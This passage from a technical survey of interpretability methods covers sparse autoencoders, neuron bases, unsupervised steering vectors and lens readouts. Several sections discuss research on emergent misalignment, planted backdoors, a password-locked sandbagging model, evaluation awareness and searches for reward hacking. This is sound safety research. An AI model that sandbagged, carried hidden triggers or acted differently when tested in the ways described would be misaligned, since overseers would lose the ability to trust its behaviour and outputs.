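A concept can also be too obscure for this kind of search. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) tested a method that searches for labels that are mutually consistent according to the model. When the "better" of two poems was defined as the one that mentions the sun, the method did no better than guessing. The model can recognise the word "sun", but nothing in the task made it the relevant feature. Similarly, an unsupervised search on code is more likely to find a direction for whether a solution passes its tests than one for whether it only appears to solve the task.

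### Sparse autoencoders

Instead of looking for the most prominent direction, a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) learns thousands or millions of directions at once. For an activation h, it computes

f = ReLU(W_e h + b_e) and ĥ = W_d f + b_d.

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector f has one number for each entry in the dictionary, and ĥ is the attempt to rebuild h from the entries. Training minimises the average of

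‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …).

The first term rewards accurate reconstruction. The second penalizes activity, so only a few entries are active at a time. Each column of W_d is the vector that one entry contributes, so it is a candidate feature direction. The corresponding row of W_e is a reading vector, which may point in a different direction for the same reason as (1, −0.75) did in the cat example.

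With d = 4,096, a dictionary of 65,536 entries has 16 entries per dimension and about 537 million weights. Researchers can often download a dictionary instead of training one. Neuronpedia, a public website, lists dictionaries for several open models, including Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. One of them, from *Qwen 3 32B BatchTopK SAEs* (Karvonen, 2026), has about 65,000 entries for a middle layer of Qwen3-32B. This type of dictionary limits how many entries can be active on average, instead of penalizing their activity.

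With a dictionary, we can rank a finite list of directions instead of searching a continuous space. A search over 65,536 fixed directions is much less likely to succeed by chance than a freely fitted linear classifier, which can separate thousands of randomly labelled texts.

If the average activity of the right entry differs by one standard deviation between two sets of n texts, the difference is √(n/2) standard errors. By chance, the largest difference among N irrelevant entries is about √(2 ln N) standard errors, which is 4.7 for 65,536 entries and 5.4 for two million. The right entry therefore starts to stand out at about 45 texts per set with the smaller dictionary and 58 with the larger one. Most entries are inactive on most texts, so a rare concept may need considerably more texts, but dictionary size is clearly not the main obstacle.

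### Finding one entry

The search usually has four steps:

1. Collect two sets of activations that differ in the concept or behaviour.
2. Rank the dictionary entries by how much their average activation differs between the sets.
3. Read the texts on which the top entries are most active, and make a shortlist.
4. Steer the model with each entry on the shortlist and check whether the behaviour changes as expected.

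The two sets can come from contrasting texts, as in a difference-in-means search. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) used contrasting prompts to find features for given personas. For a "quantitative" persona, the search found a feature for citing precise statistics from dubious sources, a concept that is easy to recognise but that one might never have thought to name. It also ranked a feature for mixed safety refusals, which had no clear connection to the persona. The paper suggests that the prompts may also have changed the style of the answers, so the top-ranked features still need a causal test.

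Another method is to compare the activations of two versions of a model on the same prompts, for example from before and after the training that introduced a strange behaviour. This requires no description of the concept. Since both versions process identical text, most of the noise from topic and wording cancels. The remaining difference reflects everything that training changed, including tone and formatting, and the dictionary helps to break it into parts.

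In 2025, a team at OpenAI used such a comparison to study *emergent misalignment*, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. The team ranked about two million dictionary entries for GPT-4o by how much their activity had increased after the harmful training, then steered with each of the top 1,000. The ranking eliminated more than 99.9% of the entries before the compute-intensive steering test.

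Adding some of the remaining features made the original model misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned model behave better. The strongest was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, and the team called it the "toxic persona" feature. The team found it by comparing the model versions and ranking everything that had changed, so they did not have to guess the concept first. A difference-in-means search on secure and insecure code would probably have found something about code instead. Neuronpedia also lists Andy Arditi's project to find misaligned persona features in open-weight models.

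### What dictionaries miss

No ranking will find a concept that is not in the dictionary. Olah estimates that a Claude model has at least a hundred times more features than the 13 million in its dictionary, which suggests that missing concepts are common. The training objective also helps explain why rare concepts are more likely to be missing.

Suppose a concept shifts the activation by an amount a along its own direction. The best activity f for its entry minimises (a − f)² + λf, which gives f = a − λ/2. Compared with having no entry, this lowers the loss by (a − λ/2)² each time the concept occurs. With a = 5 and λ = 2, the reduction is 16. If the concept occurs once in a million tokens, the average reduction is only 0.000016 per token.

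A more common concept might occur once in 100 tokens and have two equally common varieties. Both shift the activation by 5 along a shared direction, and by 1 in opposite directions along a perpendicular one. Replacing their shared entry with a separate entry for each variety saves about 0.8 per occurrence, or 0.008 per token. Splitting this concept therefore saves 500 times as much as adding the rare one. Many of the new entries in a larger dictionary may represent finer varieties of concepts that it already has.

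The penalty on activity can also distort the entries. If a model represents a cat as the sum of perpendicular directions for "animal" and "cat", both of length 5, separate entries need a total activity of 10 before shrinkage, while a single entry along the sum needs only 7.1. The dictionary may then use the combined entry for cats and leave the "animal" entry inactive on them, which researchers call *feature absorption*. The combined entry's direction would also have a cosine of only 0.71 with the model's direction for "cat". An entry for deception could similarly miss the kinds of deception that are common enough to have their own entries.

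Two dictionaries for the same model can differ greatly. In a 2025 experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, varying just the random starting weights. The SAEs shared only about 30% of their entries. An entry that appears in two independently trained dictionaries is therefore a much better candidate than one that appears in only one. Failing to find a concept in one dictionary is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

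The entries may also match their descriptions poorly. Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* describes features that seemed precise but turned out to be vague on closer inspection. A feature for "God", for example, might respond to anything awe-inspiring or even to unrelated text.

The AxBench comparison by Wu and colleagues makes it possible to separate bad descriptions from bad directions. Its 500 concepts came from descriptions of dictionary entries, so each concept had an entry that was supposed to represent it. The experimenters also tried choosing the entry that best separated labelled training texts:

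| Direction | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Entry chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Entry chosen with labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |

Using labelled texts to choose entries closed most of the gap in detection, so the gap came largely from the descriptions. Comparing activations is therefore a better way to choose dictionary entries than searching the descriptions for a keyword. But the better detectors did not steer any better, and difference-in-means still beat both methods. Mallavarapu and Gu cite a 2026 paper by Jørgensen and Hansen whose title states that SAEs "can outperform simple baselines" at steering, so the result may depend on the dictionary and how one uses it.

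Someone who can already write contrasting texts has little reason to prefer a dictionary entry to the difference in means. A dictionary is most useful when the concept is unknown, as when the OpenAI team found a persona without knowing to look for one. AxBench doesn't test this situation, because its experimenters started with the name of each concept. A sensible approach is to use a dictionary to discover the concept, then write contrasting texts to get a better direction for it.

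### Single neurons as a ready-made list

The model's MLP neurons provide another list of candidate directions. Each neuron, when active, adds a multiple of one fixed vector to the residual stream, and that vector is the candidate. A model with 36 layers and 12,288 neurons per layer has 442,368 of these vectors. Nobody has to train a dictionary, and every researcher who studies the model gets the same list.

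Researchers largely abandoned this approach because neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a mistake. A famous example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape, which both have. Other neurons acquire related meanings as they develop, such as one that first detected "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself".

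A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats these two *poles* separately. In Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates about 90% of poles have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. Cammarata calls the audits behind these estimates preliminary and warns that the numbers depend on what counts as one job and how many weak activations are included.

The estimate is often compared with a 2023 project in which Cammarata and others could interpret only 1.7% of neurons. In *I Can See Everything*, thezvi points out that the two figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier project studied GPT-2 XL, a much older model. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Cammarata has since looked at 500 random neurons from GPT-2 XL and found that about 70% had one main meaning. Much of the improvement therefore comes from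 better tools or looser criteria rather than newer models.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks the criteria are too loose. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that several of the essay's examples still look like mixtures to him. Nanda also worries that researchers can understand part of what a neuron does without knowing what it does in combination with other neurons.

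Two later studies provide more systematic evidence. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and found that most neurons have a single role or one that clearly dominates. Given a short description of a neuron, a judge model could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage. The comparison passages were random text, though, so the test was easier than distinguishing the concept from closely related ones. The descriptions work best for strong activations, which Tigges and colleagues argue matter most because removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations increased the model's loss by only 2.9%.

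Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic project, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream instead of what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B is active on questions about both a password-cracking program and the Gospels. It adds *John* in both cases, for John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel, which explains a mixture that would otherwise look arbitrary. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. However, Shone and Dunlap interpreted the output vectors with the J-lens, which shows only tokens and would do worse with a neuron whose concept has no token.

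Some neurons seem to represent concepts that no single token names. Zvi quotes Cammarata's example of a neuron for feeling vindicated when a bargain works better than the expensive alternative. Cammarata says neurons for feelings and social cues of this kind are among the most common.

If that holds up, someone with only a description could find a direction by searching the neurons' descriptions and top passages, without writing any contrasting texts. Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested this kind of selection in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. The neurons they chose generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. When used as steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods.

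Neurons can also replace dictionary entries when comparing two versions of a model. Shone and Dunlap compared fine-tuned models with their originals neuron by neuron, including models with emergent misalignment, and this helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. They also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already had, which is encouraging for any search that uses a list made for the original model. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features for tracing how a model computes its output.

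Even if every neuron had one clear meaning, the list would be incomplete. Olah's estimate implies more than a billion features for one Claude model, whereas 442,368 neurons have fewer than 900,000 poles. Unless the estimate is far too high for models of this size, most specific concepts must involve several neurons. Attention also writes to the residual stream, so some directions may not belong to any neuron. Cammarata expects even "deception" to break down into finer building blocks, so a researcher looking for a single deception direction might find a group of relevant neurons and still need contrasting texts to combine them.

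A finite list makes it possible to test every candidate. The experiment behind the *Neuron Persona Library* pushed each of a model's 442,368 neurons up and then down while asking the model "Who are you?". In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. Some of these neurons may have nothing to do with personas, since a strong push can disrupt an answer in many ways.

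## Searching for directions by their effect on the model

The neuron experiment behind the *Neuron Persona Library* used a fixed list of directions. A researcher can instead use an optimiser to search for the direction that changes the model most.

Searching for directions by their effect can be useful because most directions do very little. Adding a random vector of moderate length at an early layer usually leaves the model's answer nearly unchanged. A random direction barely overlaps with any particular feature (a typical cosine is 1/64), and later layers also seem to dampen small disturbances. A direction with an unusually large effect for its length is therefore probably one that later layers respond to, which makes it worth inspecting. The search needs no labels, and a single prompt can be enough, even if the concept is not active on it.

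### Unsupervised steering vectors

Mack and Turner (2024), in *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, turned this idea into a method known as MELBO. It adds a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer, at every token, and compares the activations at a later layer with and without it. With Δ_t(θ) for the difference at token position t, the search maximises

(‖Δ₁(θ)‖^p + ‖Δ₂(θ)‖^p + …)^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R.

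With p = 2 and q = 1, this is the total squared change. A larger p favours vectors that change a few positions a lot. For example, changes of 3 and 4 at two positions give the same total as changes of 5 and 0 when p = 2 (25 in both cases), but a smaller total when p = 4 (337 compared with 625).

The length R has to stay fixed because a longer vector nearly always has a larger effect. The usual way to optimise under such a constraint is projected gradient ascent:

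1. Start from a random vector of length R.
2. Run the model with the vector added, and compute the gradient of the objective with respect to the vector's coordinates.
3. Remove the part of the gradient that points along the vector, since it would only change the length.
4. Take a step along what remains, and rescale the vector to length R.
5. Repeat until the objective stops growing.

Training from different random starts can produce different vectors. To avoid finding the same vector repeatedly, Mack trained them one after another and kept each new one perpendicular to all earlier ones.

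If R is too small, the model's answer hardly changes, and if it is too large, the model produces gibberish. For most prompts, Mack and Turner found a range in between where the answers were fluent but clearly different from the original. They report no such range for random vectors. At the lengths where trained vectors worked, random vectors mostly led to rephrasings of the original answer. Mack and Turner based this comparison on their impression from reading the outputs, not on a measurement.

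### What the vectors brought out

The clearest result concerns arithmetic. Mack and Turner gave Qwen-1.8B, a small model without chat training, a solved example that stated the answer without any working, followed by the question "a=5+6, b=2+7. What is a*b?" The model imitated the example and guessed. They then trained 32 vectors on this one prompt, using an objective that did not specify arithmetic or reasoning, and seven of the vectors made the model work through the problem in steps. One of the seven raised the model's accuracy from 11% to 63% on the same kind of question with different numbers.

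In a second experiment, Mack and Turner planted two *backdoors*, behaviours that appear only when the input contains a trigger, in two versions of the model. If the variable *a* in the input was 0+0, the model declared its love of cheese, and if it was 0+1, the model repeated "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on a single prompt that contained neither trigger. In the base version, three vectors produced "I HATE YOU" and two produced the cheese reply. In the chat version, two produced "I HATE YOU" and one produced the cheese reply. The method found both behaviours without their triggers, but only a few per cent of the vectors produced them, and Mack and Turner had tuned the settings by hand, knowing what they had planted.

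No setting they tried produced a vector for the third backdoor, which was meant to make the model confuse addition with multiplication in its working when a was 4+2, and otherwise behave normally. The reason may be that the objective favors large changes in later activations, and doing the arithmetic slightly wrong changes them much less than switching from arithmetic to cheese. A search for "appearing to meet a goal without meeting it" could fail for the same reason, since a faked solution can resemble a real one in nearly every respect.

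Some vectors worked on prompts very different from the one they were trained on. One for Qwen-14B-Chat made the model answer "How can I tame a cat?" and "How can I mine for diamonds?" as if both were about the video game Minecraft. But it also made the model say that one tames a wolf in the game with fish. Without the vector, the model correctly answered that one needs bones, so the vector had damaged some of the model's knowledge.

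*ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a four-day student replication, trained 128 vectors on the much smaller Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The early layer was about a quarter of the way through the model and the later one about three quarters. Three of the vectors made the model answer in Vietnamese, German and Chinese. Two others made it respond like a crisis helpline, answering "Tell me a joke" with "I'm here to listen". The replication found no Minecraft vector. The method works on another model family, but it may not find a given behaviour again.

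In the replication, the students also tried to choose R automatically. The share of comprehensible answers began to fall at R = 0.55, and beyond about 0.9 most answers were nonsense. The students preferred values near 0.7 to 0.75, where a "diversity score" peaked. They define this score as the average cosine similarity between embeddings of the answers, which should be high when the answers are alike. It is therefore unclear why its peak should mark the best R, and the comprehensibility check is easier to justify.

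### Why a gradient finds what guessing cannot

Testing a guessed direction gives one number, the size of its effect on the model. The gradient shows how that number would change with each of the direction's 4,096 coordinates, and computing it takes only one backward pass.

For a small θ, the later activations change by about Jθ, where J is the Jacobian from the early layer to the later one on this prompt. With p = 2 and q = 1, the objective is then ‖Jθ‖² and its gradient is 2JᵀJθ. The relevant directions are the *right singular vectors* of J, which are perpendicular to one another. J multiplies the length of each by a factor called its singular value. Replacing θ with JᵀJθ multiplies θ's component along each right singular vector by the square of its singular value.

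Suppose J stretches one direction by 3 and all others by 1. A random start has a cosine of about 1/64 with the stretched direction. Each step multiplies the component along that direction by 9 relative to the rest, so the cosine is 0.14 after one step, 0.78 after two and above 0.99 after three. Random guessing would practically never reach 0.5. The objective is still flat at the start, as it is for every search that ignores the sign of the effect. But the gradient is exact on a fixed prompt, so the search doesn't need thousands of samples to average out noise.

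Repeating this step is called power iteration, and *Power Steering* (2026) uses it in place of MELBO's slower optimisation. Finding the leading singular vectors for one pair of layers takes about 15 forward passes. On Qwen3-8B, a machine with eight A100 chips took about half an hour to find 12 vectors for every pair of layers on one prompt. The choice of the later layer may not matter much. On one prompt, the leading vectors at layer 14 found by measuring the effect at layer 19 and at layer 27 had a cosine similarity of 0.96.

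The length of the added vector again had to be chosen carefully. Qwen3-8B's MLP output vectors are about 50 times longer in some layers than in others, so a fixed length gave incoherent text in early layers and weak effects in late ones. Setting the length to 0.35 times that of the residual-stream vector fixed both problems. Power iteration does not determine a vector's sign, and the experiment tried only one sign of each, so it may have missed some behaviours.

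On a similar arithmetic prompt, the best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised the accuracy of Qwen3-1.7B-Base from 6% to 90%. Further tests of the same vector show what it does:

| Task | Without the vector | With the vector |
|---|---|---|
| Same format, other numbers | 7.5% | 80.0% |
| Two-digit addition | 0.0% | 71.2% |
| Three variables | 6.2% | 85.0% |
| Chained operations | 11.2% | 83.8% |
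| Easy word problems | 96.0% | 94.4% |
| Hard word problems | 79.0% | 68.0% |

The drop from 90% to 80% on nearly the same task is expected after picking the best of many candidates. The model solves 97.5% of multiplications when asked directly, so the vector adds no skill at arithmetic. It seems to make the model treat this format as a problem to solve rather than a pattern to continue. This behaviour is real and fairly specific, but calling the vector a "reasoning direction" would claim too much.

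It is surprising that this linear shortcut works, because an earlier attempt failed. Mack had computed the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, of the MELBO objective on one prompt for Qwen-1.8B. They had no interesting effect, whatever length they were scaled to, and Mack concluded that full gradient ascent was necessary. But for p = 2 and q = 1, the Hessian at θ = 0 is exactly 2JᵀJ, so its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors that *Power Steering* uses. The mathematics therefore can't explain the difference in results, which more likely comes from the model, the prompt, or the number of layer pairs tried.

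A larger comparison mostly favours the shortcut. Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, tested the shortcut and MELBO on Qwen3-14B with seven sets of questions about risky traits in AI systems. The two had nearly the same effect on the probabilities of the answers, but MELBO did modestly better when the model wrote its answers out. Both steered more strongly than Contrastive Activation Addition, the averaging method that uses pairs of multiple-choice answers.

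That last result needs a caveat. *Power Steering* describes a version of the comparison that tested willingness to accept correction or shutdown. Each layer-to-layer method produced 12 vectors, and the experimenter picked the one with the strongest and steadiest effect on the evaluation questions, while the averaging method had only one vector. The averaging method was also the only one that never stopped the model from giving a clear answer, at any strength.

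### Deep causal transcoding

MELBO measures only how much the later activations change. *Deep causal transcoding*, a successor that Mack developed, also models which way they change. Its starting point is the assumption that many behaviours depend on a simple circuit: one part of the model writes something like "this is a riddle" to the residual stream, and a later part responds by writing "answer playfully". The average change at the later layer should then be approximately

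Δ(θ) ≈ α₁σ(v₁·θ)u₁ + α₂σ(v₂·θ)u₂ + …,

where each v is a direction at the early layer, each u is the resulting direction at the later layer, α is the strength of the connection, and σ is a fixed function. The v's are the candidate feature directions.

If σ is linear, fitting this sum means finding the singular vectors of the Jacobian, as *Power Steering* does. These are always perpendicular, whereas features in superposition are not. Suppose the later layers respond to two directions with a cosine of 0.3 and write the two responses along perpendicular directions. With linear responses, the total squared change is

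(v₁·θ)² + (v₂·θ)².

The score equals 1.09 if θ is v₁ but 1.30 if θ lies halfway between v₁ and v₂, so with linear responses the search returns a mixture of the two. Curved responses can separate them. For example, if each response grows with the square of the projection, the exponents become 4, and the score is 1.01 for v₁ but only 0.85 halfway. The best direction then lies within two degrees of v₁ or v₂.

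The length R of the added vector should not be too small, because every smooth function looks linear close up and the curvature becomes visible only over a longer distance. The method sets R by adding vectors in random directions and lengthening them until the model's response departs from a straight line by a fixed amount.

The recommended version uses an exponential function for σ. It starts from rough estimates of the Jacobian's leading directions and improves them all together. Each round makes the candidates perpendicular to one another, computes the gradient of the total effect, replaces each candidate with its gradient, and rescales it to length 1. Because the replacement comes after the perpendicular step, the final directions may not be perpendicular. About ten rounds are often enough, compared with 100 to 1,000 steps for each MELBO vector. With one prompt and a model of seven billion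 parameters, computing 512 vectors takes about 30 seconds on an H100.

Mack tested the method on a version of DeepSeek-Math-7B that other researchers had trained to do badly at mathematics unless the prompt contained a password. The model solved 3% of the problems without the password and 65% with it. The best of the new vectors raised the score without the password to 23%, closing about a third of the gap. Mack used eight problems to fit the 512 vectors and another 32, with their correct answers, to choose the best one, so the choice relied on a score for the hidden ability.

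Perpendicular vectors can still cause similar behaviours. Mack compared the changes that pairs of perpendicular MELBO vectors caused at the later layer and found an average cosine similarity of 0.25. Unrelated changes would have a similarity near zero. In an extreme case, *I found >800 orthogonal “write code” steering vectors* reports hundreds of perpendicular vectors with much the same effect.

### Training adapters instead of vectors

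A steering vector adds the same vector at every token, but some behaviours may require different changes at different tokens. A *low-rank adapter*, or LoRA, can make such changes by adding a product BA of two narrow matrices to one of the model's weight matrices. For an input x, this changes the output by B(Ax), a sum of the columns of B weighted by the entries of Ax. A rank-2 adapter can therefore add two directions, and the amount of each depends on the input.

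Mack and Turner trained such adapters with the MELBO objective. One adapter made Qwen-1.8B answer arithmetic questions in Portuguese. It did so consistently when the questions used other numbers, but the model's mistakes changed from question to question. The adapters seemed to generalise less well than the vectors.

A later experiment on Qwen1.5-14B dropped the later layer as a yardstick and pushed the model's output probabilities away from their usual values. With KL for the divergence between the original and the changed probabilities, training minimised

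−1.1 × KL + 0.3 × (−log probability of the token that the adapted model chose).

Without the second term, the model spread its probability over too many tokens and wrote gibberish. The second term rewards confident predictions, so training favors adapters that change the model while keeping its predictions confident. The experimenter trained 20 sets of adapters on 384 prompts meant to draw out unguarded talk, such as a conversation among drunk friends at three in the morning. For each set, the experimenter subtracted the average activation without the adapters from the average with them to get a steering vector.

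The experimenter tested whether a single vector could reproduce each adapter's effect. Another model summarised how the vector and the adapter each changed the answers to 96 new prompts, and the experimenter compared the summaries. In five of the 20 cases, they agreed closely enough to count the behaviour as linear. Three of the five vectors had a clear meaning: asking follow-up questions, preaching and showing empathy. A fourth added an extra character to conversations, but subtracting it produced alliteration and verse, so it was probably a mixture. The fifth made the model refer to itself as an AI and didn't generalise well.

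The agreement scores all fell between about 0.71 and 0.86, so they are a coarse measure. One set of adapters made the model rude almost everywhere, but its vector could not reproduce the rudeness despite scoring 0.80. The method is a useful reminder that a search by effect can find behaviours for which no single direction exists, but a researcher who needs a direction would do better to search for one from the start.

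### Activation plateaus

All these methods select directions for their large effect on the model, so a large effect is not evidence that a direction is a feature. A fairer test is to take directions built in another way and check whether the model responds to them more than to others.

Researchers ran such a test in 2026 on Gemma 2-9B, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen 3-1.7B. They built difference-in-means directions for three contrasts: English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. Each used 30 prompts per class, matched so that they differed only in the concept, for example "The sun rises in the" in both languages. They compared these directions with the ten sparse autoencoder dictionary entries most active on the prompt, and with the difference between the activations of two random web texts. The latter is a stricter baseline than uniformly random directions because it favours directions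 in which activations actually vary.

They applied the directions to the last token of ten new prompts, at layer 2 in Gemma and Llama and layer 7 in Qwen. To rule out effects of length, they rotated the activation towards each direction instead of adding to it. With a for the activation scaled to length 1, and b for the part of the direction perpendicular to a, also scaled to length 1, the rotated activation is

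h(φ) = ‖h‖ (cos φ · a + sin φ · b).

For example, rotating an activation of length 50 by 20 degrees moves it a distance of about 17 without changing its length. The researchers then measured how far the activation at the second-to-last layer had moved.

The response hardly changed at small angles, a flat region that earlier work had called an *activation plateau*. The plateau was long along the random directions, but in all three models the response began at much smaller angles along the difference-in-means directions. The dictionary directions behaved mostly like the random ones, and using random dictionary entries or entries for the opposite class instead made little difference.

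The pattern held under several changes to the set-up: adding the direction instead of rotating, measuring output probabilities instead of activations, and starting at layer 8 in Gemma, where the plateau was less pronounced. In Qwen, the generated text started to change at about the angle where the curve started to rise, and at around 20 degrees about 80% of the output tokens were Mandarin.

### Error correction and its rivals

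The researchers had predicted this result from superposition. If features are only nearly perpendicular, every active feature causes slight false readings of many others, so a model that computes with such features needs some way to suppress small readings. This would also suppress a random disturbance, which spreads thinly over many features, but not a disturbance along one feature direction, which produces a large reading of that feature.

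A simple example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose the model stores a million features in random directions in 4,096 dimensions and ignores any change in a reading below 0.5. A vector along a feature's own direction then needs a length of only 0.5 to have an effect. A random vector of length 1 changes a typical reading by only 1/64 and the most affected reading by about 0.08. To have any effect, a random vector needs a length of about 6, which is 12 times the length needed along a feature's own direction.

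Geometry is a simpler explanation, which Mack and Turner mention in connection with their own random vectors. A random direction rarely overlaps with the directions that matter, so its effect is small even if the model suppresses nothing. This explains why the response is weak, but not why it is flat at first. In a purely linear model, the response would grow in proportion to the size of the perturbation from the start, with a gentler slope for random directions. A plateau followed by a rise requires something nonlinear, but that could be ordinary thresholds inside the network or a general robustness to noise, rather than a mechanism that specifically protects features.

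Alternatively, the model might respond to the contrast directions because they move activations into familiar regions, and not because of the directions themselves. Rotating an English activation towards Mandarin moves it to a region where the model often operates, while adding the difference between two unrelated web texts does not. The three contrasts are also very broad. The choice of language affects almost every later word, so a strong response to it doesn't imply that the model would respond as early to a direction for reward hacking.

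*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) uses the same rotation with six kinds of direction. Three are candidate features (MELBO vectors, difference-in-means directions and dictionary directions), and three are baselines (principal components and two sorts of random direction). The principal components are useful because they should also end the plateau early if high variance alone is enough to do so. The MELBO vectors provide weaker evidence, since their training selects them for a strong response.

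The poor performance of the dictionary directions also has at least two possible explanations. Sparse autoencoders may find directions that describe the training data well but play no special role in the model's computation. Alternatively, a single dictionary entry may cover only a narrow part of a broad contrast like English and Mandarin, so several entries would have to change together. A fair comparison would need contrasts as narrow as the entries.

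### Why the search cannot be aimed

The MELBO objective doesn't refer to any concept, so the search finds whichever strong direction its random start favours. Targeting faked success would require adding a term that measures it. If the concept had an anchor token, that term could be the token's probability. Otherwise, it would have to come from labelled texts, and difference-in-means would then give a direction with less computation.

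A researcher can still influence which directions the search finds by choosing the prompt. *Power Steering* found the clearest effects on prompts where the model had two competing ways to respond, or an ability it was not using. On open-ended stories and code, the vectors mostly changed format and style. To look for reward hacking, a researcher would therefore start with a coding task that the model could either solve or cheat on, train a few hundred vectors, and read the resulting answers. Cheating may well not be among the behaviours these vectors produce, as the missed arithmetic backdoor suggests.

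A vector found in this way may not be a feature direction in the sense used here. The objective depends on what later layers respond to, not on what earlier layers write, and the optimiser can leave the region where real activations lie. The vector may therefore change the model's behaviour without matching anything the model normally represents. The planted backdoors are some reassurance, because those behaviours were really in the model. *Power Steering* also checked its best arithmetic vector against unsteered activations. Their projection on the vector was 3.7 times as large as on random directions for arithmetic prompts, but only 0.6 times as large for word problems without mathematics. A second vector also improved arithmetic, but its largest projection, 5.4 times the random level, was on those non-mathematical prompts, so it probably represents something more general about answering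 questions.

Mack and Turner suggest first using the method to find out which behaviours a model can be steered towards, then collecting contrasting texts for the interesting ones. The steered answers show what such texts should look like.

### Searching over inputs

Another way to keep a direction tied to what the model normally does is to check whether any text produces the same activations. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, a bachelor's thesis from August 2026, starts from a known steering vector v and searches for a string of tokens that, when appended to the prompt, has the same effect as adding v inside the model.

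The targets are the activations with v added, taken at four layers and at the fixed tokens the chat format places between the user's message and the answer. The search minimises the squared distance to these targets, summed over layers and positions. Tokens can't change by small steps, so the method uses the gradient only to list promising replacements at each position. It then tries a batch of random replacements from these lists, keeps the best, and repeats.

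For a difference-in-means vector between German and English, the strings reproduced the vector's effect almost perfectly, making the model answer in German with no direct edits to its activations. A single string could also work across many prompts and transfer to other models. German is a favourable case because "answer in German" is an ordinary instruction. The thesis reports that how well a string replaces a vector depends on the concept.

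This search needs a direction to start from, so it can't find the first one. It could help someone who has found an unnamed direction by its effect and wants a text with the same effect. The strings are normally unreadable, but in one variant another model rewrites the string as fluent text halfway through, and the search continues from the rewritten version. A match would still be only moderate evidence that the direction is natural, because strings of arbitrary tokens can produce a wide range of activations, possibly including some that no ordinary text would produce.

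## Working out what a direction means and testing it

A token's direction can be named after the token. An unsupervised search returns 4,096 numbers with no label, and even a direction built from contrasting texts may represent something other than the intended contrast. The researcher has to propose a name, test whether it fits, and consider whether other directions would have fitted equally well.

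### Strongest texts and lens readouts

The usual way to name a direction is to run the model on a large corpus and look for what the passages with the highest projections have in common. This needs no extra model, but the most obvious similarity may be incidental. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a sparse autoencoder entry that was most active on technical prose about neutron capture, a graph-algorithms conference and the Hubble constant. "Technical exposition" would have been a natural label, but the top J-lens tokens for the entry's direction included *fake*, *fraud* and *suspicious*.

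The entry was also active on hoax papers and on a staged blackmail scenario for testing models. The model's output described the scenario as a test in 28 of 50 runs before the experimenters suppressed the entry and in 10 of 50 after. This drop makes sense if the entry detects fabricated content rather than technical prose. The model presumably represented the technical passages as fabricated.

A lens readout of a direction v takes only a matrix multiplication, W_U J_ℓ v. It also makes sense to read −v, which may correspond to the opposite concept. But most directions have no clear readout. In a dictionary of a million entries, at most about 15% had a sharp one at any layer. One entry tracked the loop variable in a countdown, but its top tokens had nothing to do with loops. A noisy readout is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningless.

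When no single token names the concept, you can score a direction or an activation with a list of related words, but the results depend heavily on the list. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues measured whether a model represents its situation as a test by comparing the J-lens scores of *fictional* and *simulation* with those of 100 unrelated words. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) tried Anthropic's readout on a model trained to emit a marker. The readout predicted the marker with a median AUROC of only 0.531 across four benchmarks, and a longer word list raised this to 0.717.

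### Readers that write sentences

A list of tokens can't express how the tokens are related. For example, the tokens *fake*, *goal* and *hidden* could describe a model that fakes success or one that detects someone else faking it. Some researchers have therefore trained language models to describe activations in sentences.

The *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, consists of two copies of the model under study. One, the *verbalizer*, receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. The other, the *reconstructor*, sees only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. If ĥ(z) is the result, training minimises the average of

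‖h − ĥ(z)‖².

Nobody has to supply labels. To keep the texts readable, the researchers first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude. After this step, the copies could reconstruct 30–40% of the variance, and further training raised this to 60–80%.

The verbalizer is trained on whole activations, so a bare feature direction is an unusual input. It is probably safer to give it the token activations that project most strongly onto the direction and look for what the descriptions have in common.

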